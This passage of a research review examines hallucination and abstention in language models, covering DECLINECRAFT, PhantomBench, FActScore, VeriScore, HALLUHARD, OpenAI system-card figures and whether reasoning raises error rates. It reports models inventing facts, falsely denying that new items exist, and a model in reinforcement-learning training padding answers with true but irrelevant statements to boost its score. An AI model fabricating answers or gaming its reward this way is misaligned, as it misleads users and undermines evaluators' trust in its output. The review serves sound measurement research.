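*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) does compare the same weights, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The game's developer keeps adding items, which a wiki documents on dated pages. Thakur and colleagues collected the wiki's pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and 170 pages created later. A language model then wrote 300 questions that required a fact from the newer pages and 700 that were answerable from the older ones. A second model checked the questions against the older pages, and the researchers read all 300 unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones.

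One question describes a player riding a horse across the plains and asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on this armor until 29 July 2025. The older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Three models responded in different ways:

- **Abstention.** Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents it had received did not contain the answer, and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor existed.
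- **Premise denial.** Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It added that golden horse armor provides 7.
- **Invented answer.** Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, replied that the armor provides 8 points.

Thakur and colleagues mainly measure the correct abstention rate, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model admits that it lacks the answer. They do not count guesses as correct, nor premise denials, in which a model asserts, without the knowledge to do so, that the thing asked about does not exist.

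Abstentions and denials can be hard to tell apart. The judge's instructions use the example of a made-up block called a sculk lantern. Replying that you would need to know whether the block exists counts as an abstention, but asking what the user means because "that block does not exist" counts as a denial. The judge's labels matched the majority label from three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and most of the disputed responses began with an abstention and ended with a denial.

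Some developers don't publish the date their training data ends, so their models could have seen the newer pages in training. To check this, the researchers scored every model's answers to the 300 questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did best without documents, even compared with the models that have no published date. It scored 19.8%, but its training data ends in June 2024, before any of these pages existed, so its correct answers were probably lucky guesses based on how older items work. A lucky guess still counts as a failure to abstain, because an older rule may not apply to a new item.

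### Thinking on and off without documents

Thakur and colleagues ran 13 models with thinking on and off. In the first condition, the models had no documents. The prompt told them that if their own knowledge did not contain the answer, they should reply that they didn't know.

Thinking lowered the correct abstention rate by 14 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and no model had a significant increase. The table shows seven of the models, along with their results when they also received passages from the older wiki pages.

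| Model | No documents, thinking off → on | With documents, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% → 6.7% | 87.7% → 73.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% → 11.4% | 44.7% → 60.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.3% → 15.6% | 52.0% → 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.0% → 22.2% | 35.0% → 63.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 17.0% → 2.8% | 57.7% → 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% → 6.7% | 83.3% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 0.5% | 36.0% → 15.6% |

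Individual models varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost almost 40 points each, while models that already seldom abstained could not drop much further. The six Qwen3 models dropped by an average of 18 points, compared with 10.5 for the other seven models.

The rates leave out responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which could distort the comparison. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B finished only 129 of the 300 questions in both modes. Its rate fell by 15.6 points overall but only 7 on those 129. Across all models, the average drop is still about 13 points when each model is compared only on questions it finished in both modes, so unfinished responses explain very little of the result.

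On those matched questions, thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and 309 into invented answers. Only 51 denials and 132 invented answers became abstentions. Randomness in the wording can't easily explain this imbalance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows why a test of ordinary recall would miss this. With thinking on, it attempted 96% of the answerable questions instead of 70%, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.8% to 38.5%. But it also almost stopped abstaining on the 300 questions it couldn't answer. Across the 13 models, thinking raised accuracy on the answerable questions by an average of only 1.1 points, so most of them gained much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

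### Should a premise denial count as an abstention?

The finding changes if premise denials count as declining to answer, as they do in many tests that use false premises. Thakur and colleagues repeat the analysis under this more lenient rule in their Appendix I. Turning thinking on then raises the average rate by 1.9 points instead of lowering it by 14. The rate falls significantly for three models and rises significantly for five.

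The lenient rule counts only invented answers as failures, and their share fell slightly with thinking on, even though some abstentions had turned into invented answers. Thinking must therefore also have turned many invented answers into denials. It made these models less likely to admit ignorance but, on average, no more likely to invent facts about an unfamiliar item.

There is a good case for the lenient rule. A player who has copper horse armor in the game will see at once that the model is out of date, but may well believe an invented figure of 8 points. The denial also agrees with the model's training data, so under Bang and colleagues' definition it is arguably outdated rather than hallucinated. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether such a warning would reduce denials.

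The case for the strict rule is that the denial is false and the model had no grounds for it, since something missing from old documents may exist now. Thakur and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI agents that act on another model's output, because an agent may not notice that a denial is unsupported, whereas a person who has just read about a new law probably would.

Another argument for the strict rule is that a model often can't tell whether an unfamiliar name is new or made up. Saying that the thing doesn't exist is correct if someone invented the name but false if the thing appeared last month, while "I don't know of it" is true in both cases. The strict rule therefore rewards the better habit on questions about things that may be recent. The rule shouldn't be used to support a claim that thinking makes models fabricate more, since the count of invented answers doesn't show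 that.

Neither rule treats every denial sensibly. Qwen3-32B's reply contained a denial, a wrong value of 0 points and an unrequested value for golden armor. The lenient rule gives this full credit, although a player who believed the 0 would be just as misinformed as one who believed the 8. The strict rule gives no more credit to a model that only expresses doubt that the item is real, but does so too firmly. Separate labels for denials with and without a substitute answer would make the results easier to interpret.

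The choice of rule also affects comparisons between developers. When given documents, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Under the lenient rule, which also counts denials, the rates are 72.0% and 73.9%. Newer models tend to give more denials, so they look better than older ones only under that rule.

### The same questions with documents

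In the second condition, each model received five passages from the older wiki pages and could also use its own knowledge. Across all 27 models, with each thinking setting counted separately, the average correct abstention rate rose from 17.1% to 56.4%. The passages couldn't contain the answers, but they probably helped because a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond armor makes the absence of copper easier to notice.

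The effect of thinking then depended on the model. The average across all 13 models fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance, but the six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points and the other seven lost an average of 11.6. With thinking, Qwen3-8B switched from inventing an answer to abstaining on 69 questions and did the reverse on 4. Gemma 4 31B switched from abstaining to giving a denial on 58 questions and did the reverse on 3.

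Thinking may have helped the Qwen3 models by letting them compare the question with the passages before answering. But other families, including the newer Qwen3.5, showed the opposite result, so this can't be a general benefit of thinking, and the 14-point drop without documents doesn't predict how a model will behave in a business system that supplies them.

When models could request up to two more rounds of passages, their average correct abstention rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS-120B, which always thinks, was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the older pages were written. It invented three types when given no documents and correctly abstained when given five passages. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and described the Magma Cube.

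Training a model specifically to abstain more than halved its accuracy. Trust-Align 3B, which its developers fine-tuned to abstain when documents lack the answer, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

Thakur and colleagues' results come from one game, and the 13 models tested don't include the largest current systems. The matched design makes the study the strongest evidence on how thinking affects abstention, but the size of the effect could be quite different for other subjects or newer models.

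### Invented terms and events

*PhantomBench* asks about things that never existed, so the right response is to deny the premise. To build it, Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into 62,411 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as possibly real, and removing those names made little difference to the results.

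The questions either ask whether something exists or assume it does by asking what it means, when it appeared or where it is found. The judge counts a response as a hallucination if it gives information about the invented thing as though it were real. Expressing doubt and pointing out the problem with the question both count as abstaining. The table shows hallucination rates on a sample of 1,060 invented terms, with the averages for the six ordinary models calculated from their separate results.

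| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models, average | 16% | 36% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one of the six | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |

The reasoning models did better than the average non-reasoning model when asked directly whether a term existed, but worse on the other questions. GPT-OSS-20B could evidently recognize most of the terms as unreal when the question prompted it to check, but it often failed to check when the question assumed the term was real. This suggests that it fails partly because it accepts the user's premise, rather than because it lacks knowledge.

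*PhantomBench* describes these results as agreeing with earlier findings that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Neither reasoning model is compared with its non-reasoning counterpart. The six ordinary models have between 7 and 12 billion weights, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has 32 billion. Size seems to affect the results, since Qwen3-32B had a higher hallucination rate than Qwen3-14B on every type of question. Gemma 3 12B, which doesn't reason, also did worse than both reasoning models on every type.

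Like *PhantomBench*, Thakur and colleagues' lenient scoring accepts answers that deny the question's premise, but it showed no overall increase in invented answers when the same model weights were tested with and without thinking. The higher rates in *PhantomBench* may therefore reflect how the two reasoning models were trained, or the difference in questions, more than thinking itself.

GPT-OSS-20B's rate was lower at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question, but many of the medium-effort responses never finished. For questions about place, almost all low-effort responses reached a final answer but only 25% of medium-effort ones did, so the fall in the rate from 73% to 44% compares very different sets of questions. At high effort, so few responses finished that the paper gives no rates.

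The comparison for questions about the meaning of terms is more reliable, because 80% of the medium-effort responses finished. Even if every unfinished response had hallucinated, the medium-effort rate would have been about 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that hallucination rises steadily with more thinking, at least for this type of question.

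An abstention can also contain false statements. The researchers read 64 responses that the judge had accepted as abstentions and found invented or incorrect information in 11 of them. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen3-8B correctly questioned whether it had happened, but then made up an incident in which a train derailment in Atlanta held up a Delta plane. The hallucination rate on this test can therefore understate how many false statements a model makes.

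### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues tested when models abstain in a separate experiment from their main test of long conversations. They asked 350 short questions about art, research papers, geography, history and science. For art and research papers, they used the same question templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones. In one question they asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an artwork that doesn't exist, and in another they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar.

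The effect of thinking differed between developers. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking on, especially when the subject was real but obscure, while DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to abstain less. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge, but this is hard to test without a way to identify effective thinking other than by its results. Each category has only 50 questions, so small differences within a category mean little.

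The GPT-5.2 result is still evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models less likely to abstain. It also comes from a closer comparison than the one in *AbstentionBench*, where the reasoning model had an extra round of fine-tuning by another developer. The two versions of GPT-5.2 differ in their reasoning setting.

The models generally abstained more on the invented items than on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because the training data contains a little information about an obscure painting, enough to prompt a guess, but none about an invented one. If they are right, tests that use only invented things may underestimate how often a model guesses about real but obscure ones.

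*PhantomBench* seems to point the other way, since it presents invented names as a stand-in for rare ones. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare things, but only at 0.31 with those for common things. But the high correlation only means that models and questions with more abstentions on invented names also tend to have more on rare ones. The rates themselves can still differ, so a test with invented names may rank models sensibly but overstate how well they handle obscure facts.

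## Long answers checked claim by claim

Unlike a short answer, an answer of several paragraphs can be mostly true but contain a few false statements, so researchers check it claim by claim.

### From an answer to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed this method using biographies. They asked models to write about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and scored each response in four steps:

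1. Split the response into short statements that each contain one piece of information. A sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 of these on average.
2. Search Wikipedia for evidence about each statement.
3. Label each relevant statement as supported or not supported.
4. Divide the supported statements by all the labelled ones. This share is the response's precision, and the remainder is what later studies usually call the hallucination rate.

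One response said that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week. That claim counted as an error, and the response still got credit for its true ones. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims per response, excluding responses in which the model abstained. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

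In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Some questions are about objects, such as a person or place, and others are about concepts. The researchers also built a checker called SAFE, which uses a language model to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own and to discard irrelevant claims. For each remaining claim, the model searches Google several times and judges whether the results support it.

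SAFE sometimes extracts claims that aren't worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE split a description of Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. It also extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number. Trivial claims are nearly always true, so they lower the hallucination rate without making the answer better. Song and colleagues' checker, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute. Human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

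Checking long answers claim by claim is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an average response of 14 sentences contains 23 claims, and that VeriScore makes about 60 calls to models and search engines to check them, which takes roughly 100 seconds.

### Why precision isn't enough

Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its precision by writing less. They also found that, for every model they tested, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggest this happens because basic facts such as nationality come first and are common in training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A model that stops after two sentences will therefore tend to look more factual than one that continues.

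LongFact's combined score, F1@K, also takes into account how much the model wrote. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, then:

- Precision = *S* / *T*
- Recall@K = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if *S* is 0

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that *K* is the number of supported claims beyond which the reader gains nothing from more. Researchers have to choose *K*, and Song and colleagues used the median number of claims across all the models for a given type of question.

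The following invented example compares a short answer with a longer one.

| | 20 claims, 20% false | 40 claims, 15% false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 16 | 34 |
| False claims | 4 | 6 |
| F1@K with *K* = 20 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| F1@K with *K* = 40 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The longer answer contains two more false claims, even though it has a lower hallucination rate and a higher combined score. It may still be better for a reader who wants the 18 extra facts and can check them, but it is worse for someone who wanted a brief answer and will believe all of it.

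F1@K can also reward guessing, as SimpleQA's F-score does. While *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*), which gives the same threshold as SimpleQA's. An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. Once *S* reaches *K*, an extra claim helps only if its chance of being true is higher than the share of the answer's existing claims that are true.

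*Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids a fixed *K* by measuring recall against a list of facts drawn from documents about the question. A simpler solution is to report precision and the number of supported claims separately.

### Reasoning models on six sets of questions

The main study to find reasoning models worse at long answers, Meta's *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), took the simpler approach. It compared R1 with V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, on questions from LongFact, the FActScore biographies and four other collections of requests for factual information. VeriScore checked the answers. The table shows precision, except in the last row.

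| Questions | V3 → R1 | Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75.0% → 65.3% | 73.6% → 56.7% |
| FAVA | 63.0% → 50.8% | 57.8% → 44.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 66.9% → 55.5% | 65.7% → 53.1% |
| Biography | 39.8% → 31.8% | 26.5% → 15.5% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.3% → 14.8% | 22.6% → 13.9% |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.9% → 50.1% | 62.2% → 46.1% |
| Average | 55.0% → 44.7% | 51.4% → 38.3% |
| Supported claims per answer | 30.7 → 27.0 | 21.9 → 27.3 |

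The reasoning model had lower precision in all 12 comparisons. QwQ at least gave the reader more supported claims than its counterpart, but R1 gave fewer. Dividing the supported claims by precision on each set gives a rough estimate of how many unsupported claims an average answer contained, which is about 25 for V3 and 32 for R1, and about 20 for Qwen2.5-32B and 43 for QwQ. (The same calculation overstates the one such count that Chen and colleagues published for an existing model by about a fifth.)

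This result is harder to excuse than R1's result in Vectara's summary test, which counted true additions from background knowledge against the model. Here they count in R1's favour if the search finds support for them. R1 also recalled more facts than V3 in the closed-book tests, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its lower precision.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported even when the evidence is inconclusive, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% of them and contradicted only 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague or the results didn't mention part of it. If R1 tends to make claims that are harder to look up, some of its disadvantage may come from the search. Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results.

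Both pairs also consist of separately trained models. Chen and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning focused on mathematics and programming and neglected factuality. Comparing finished models can't test that explanation, but the researchers also trained their own model.

### Training a model to reason about facts

Chen and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that answers directly. They first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning followed by an answer, choosing the most precise of ten attempts at each question. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

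Reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*

*F* is the number of supported claims in the answer and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ weight the last two. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

The relevance term proved essential. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The table shows averages over the six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's.

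| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

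The model with the highest precision was the least useful, because it padded its answers with true but irrelevant statements. Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. Its answers contained about half as many unsupported claims as the original model's and about a quarter more supported ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from writing less.

The trained model, which wrote out its reasoning, did much better than the non-reasoning original. Long reasoning is therefore compatible with more factual answers, but the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because it includes no model that received the same reward while answering directly. Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores. They ran it with a different language model each time, but the trained model may still have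 learned to write claims that suit this kind of checker.

### OpenAI's claim-level results

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two kinds of claim-by-claim test. In one, models with web browsing answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access checked the answers for errors. In the other, models answered LongFact and FActScore questions with and without browsing. The judge, o3, listed the claims in each answer, looked them up in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

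OpenAI's charts *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* give results for two reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and o3, and two faster models, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o.

| Model | ChatGPT prompts: false claims | ChatGPT prompts: responses with a major error | ChatGPT prompts: correct claims per response | LongFact objects, no browsing: false claims | Biographies, no browsing: false claims |
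|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The results for o3 and GPT-4o on the ChatGPT prompts are an example of the length effect. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were false, but it made more claims than GPT-4o, and slightly more of its responses contained a major error. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

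The gap on biographies is far larger. Without browsing, o3's share of false claims was more than four times GPT-4o's, and o4-mini's was 37.7%. When o3 could browse, its share fell to 5.7%, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The card doesn't list the number of claims in these biographies, so GPT-4o may have done better partly by writing less about people it had little information about.

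An earlier OpenAI reasoning model did much worse on this test than the faster model of its time, but its successor, gpt-5-thinking, did better than gpt-5-main. It had about half gpt-5-main's share of false claims on ChatGPT prompts and on biographies, and it also made more correct claims on the ChatGPT prompts. The two were almost equal on LongFact. They are separate models, so this isn't a matched comparison either, and OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models specifically to hallucinate less.

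These rates aren't comparable with Meta's. VeriScore found no support for 25% of V3's claims on LongFact, while OpenAI's grader, o3, found errors in about 1% of GPT-4o's. o3 could browse for evidence and had a separate label for uncertain claims, so it probably used a much narrower definition of an error.

The figures in OpenAI's later system cards aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that the GPT-5.2 card gives false-claim shares of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of responses with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, in the same order. Compared with the original card, GPT-5 Thinking's share of false claims fell by three quarters while its share of responses with a major error rose by half, so the test must have changed.

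The share of responses with an error is larger than the share of false claims because each response contains several claims. If each of *n* claims has an independent chance *p* of being false, at least one is false with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1.1%, that probability is about 7% for 7 claims and 42% for 50.

According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. This compares two model generations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

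For its newest major model, OpenAI changed the unit of measurement to the whole response. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. These conversations favor any model that doesn't share the older models' mistakes, and scoring whole responses makes longer answers look worse even if their claims are equally reliable.

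OpenAI also advertised a rate of 4.2% for Astra, against 12.2% for Sol, on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a capability-hallucination evaluation that measures misleading claims about the model's own abilities. This is probably the same test, in which case the figure has little to do with factual answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the rate to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told her that the system card didn't even give the number of test items.

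### Three-turn conversations with citations

By the time of GPT-5, LongFact had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. Fan and colleagues designed HALLUHARD to be harder, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Except in programming, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

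To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations, and randomly chose five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. The judge searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if any detail in its citation is wrong or if the source supports only part of the claim. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, which they exclude.

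In programming, the judge reads the whole response. A response fails if it tries to install or import a nonexistent package, or uses a nonexistent function or option. All 200 programming conversations count, which gives 600 responses.

The table shows hallucination rates with thinking off and on.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 52.8% → 46.9% | 46.4% → 33.5% | 56.4% → 55.7% |
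| Research papers | 91.1% → 87.3% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 90.1% → 88.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 92.8% → 83.8% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 89.0% → 88.1% |
| Programming | 50.3% → 41.2% | 36.8% → 32.2% | 67.8% → 74.6% |
| Average | 71.8% → 64.8% | 58.8% → 53.8% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

Thinking lowered the average hallucination rate of both OpenAI models. DeepSeek's average rose slightly, but only because of programming, and its rates fell a little in the other three subjects. These comparisons are much more closely matched than Meta's pairs, and overall they show the opposite result. They also involve newer models, so the disagreement may reflect better training since R1 and QwQ as well as the difference in method.

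More thinking did not steadily improve the results. The next table shows the legal questions at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 |
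| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came between no reasoning and low effort. Claude's hallucination rate hardly changed, although it cited nearly 50% more sources at high effort than at low. GPT-5.2 also cited more sources as effort rose, and Fan and colleagues note that longer, more detailed responses create more opportunities to hallucinate.

Choosing five claims per answer gives long and short answers equal weight, but it doesn't measure the total number of errors. Thinking lowered the average hallucination rate on the three subjects with citations from 78.9% to 72.7% for GPT-5 and from 66.2% to 60.9% for GPT-5.2. For either model, an answer with about 9% more claims would contain as many hallucinated ones as before. GPT-5.2's legal answers at high effort would need about 80% more claims to reach that point. Fan and colleagues argue that the sampling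 also stops a model from benefiting by making fewer, less informative claims. This works only partly, because a model that sticks to safe generalities will still have a low rate.

Follow-up questions add another source of error, because the model's input then includes its own earlier answers. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the subjects with citations, but fell in programming, probably because the questions became narrower. On the research questions, about 20% of GPT-5.2's incorrect first-turn references reappeared in later turns with thinking off, and 12.5% with thinking on. For GPT-5, turning thinking on raised the share from about 5% to 9%, so thinking doesn't reliably stop a model from repeating its mistakes.

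Web search reduced hallucinations more than thinking did. It lowered the average hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims.

### How often the judges are wrong

Two graduate students took around ten hours to check more than 120 claims from ten HALLUHARD responses about research papers. They agreed on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases. The HALLUHARD judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims and SAFE matched it on 81.8%, a difference of only seven or eight claims.

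Fan and colleagues attribute SAFE's weakness to its evidence, which consists of short search snippets instead of whole pages. SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. VeriScore also relies on snippets, so Meta's results have the same weakness.

Missing evidence is a problem for human checkers too. Min and colleagues' annotators marked the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* as unsupported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other, but she could still have been in it.

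Human labels are an imperfect standard. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements that researchers examined, so it was probably wrong on at least 7% of all claims (24% of the 28% where they disagreed). OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT prompts agreed with people on 75% of claims, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tended to find more real errors than people did.

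Errors of this size affect comparisons less than they affect the rates themselves. Suppose a judge flags a share *d* of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones. If the true hallucination rate is *h*, the measured rate is *d* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*), and the measured gap between two models is (*d* − *f*) times the true gap. With *d* = 90% and *f* = 15%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, but the model that hallucinates more still has the higher measured rate.

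This holds only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about both models. If thinking leads a model to make more specific claims or cite more obscure sources, the judge may more often miss the evidence and wrongly flag true claims, which would make the measured rate too high with thinking on. The students' check doesn't separate responses by thinking mode, so it can't show whether this happened in HALLUHARD.

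## The arguments that reasoning models are worse or better

People usually state the claim that reasoning models hallucinate more in a single sentence, but it rests on four premises:

1. Reasoning models have higher measured hallucination rates than models that answer directly.
2. Those rates track false statements that matter to users.
3. Reasoning, or the training for it, causes the gap.
4. The gap holds across different tests.

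Someone could accept every published number and still reject the conclusion that reasoning models are worse, for example by arguing that the extra errors are harmless or that the models being compared also differ in age and size.

### The case in the press

The argument reached most people through *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (Metz and Weise, 2025), a New York Times article that The Star reprinted. It opens with a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, that falsely told customers they could no longer use the software on more than one computer. Some cancelled their accounts. The article cites OpenAI's recall results and Vectara's rates for R1 and o3, and concludes that reasoning systems are "generating more errors, not fewer".

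Metz and Weise report two explanations. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, said that systems trained in this way focus on one task and start forgetting others. Metz and Weise add that a model can hallucinate at each step of its reasoning, so errors can compound. But Hannaneh Hajishirzi of the University of Washington said that researchers still don't know exactly how these models work, even though her team had built a tool that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data.

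The article's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. The article doesn't say whether Cursor's bot used a reasoning model. It extends the trend to Google without giving a figure, and chance could explain the gap on Vectara's leaderboard between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version. The highest hallucination rate it reports, 79%, is for o4-mini, a small model, and OpenAI had explained in its system card that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

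The two explanations are more useful because they can be tested against other results. If training for reasoning made models forget facts, those models should do worse in closed-book tests. Yao and colleagues found that most of the partly trained models did worse, but R1 and the other three fully trained models did not. Forgetting may therefore explain some failures, but probably not R1's.

How much errors compound depends on whether the model catches its own mistakes. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, about 39% of responses will contain at least one. If the model corrects nine errors in ten, the share with an uncorrected error falls to about 5%. Developers train reasoning models to check their work and start again, so a long chain of steps can remove errors as well as add them.

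### Li and Ng's three causes

Li and Ng (2025) developed the argument much further in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They identify three ways that reinforcement learning could lead to hallucinations when it gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

One is unstable training. Most attempts at a hard question earn no reward and leave the model unchanged, while an occasional success changes it a lot. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, Li and Ng put the variance of the update at about *p*(1 − *p*) × *G*², where *G* is the size of the update after a success. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches zero, although Li and Ng describe the variance as extremely high when *p* is small. The variance does grow relative to the square of the average update.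 That ratio is (1 − *p*) / *p*, which equals 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts.

Another is randomness. A model that seldom finds the correct answer has to keep trying different ones, which makes false answers more likely. Li and Ng's proof assumes that training must preserve some minimum amount of exploration, but doesn't derive that minimum from the reward.

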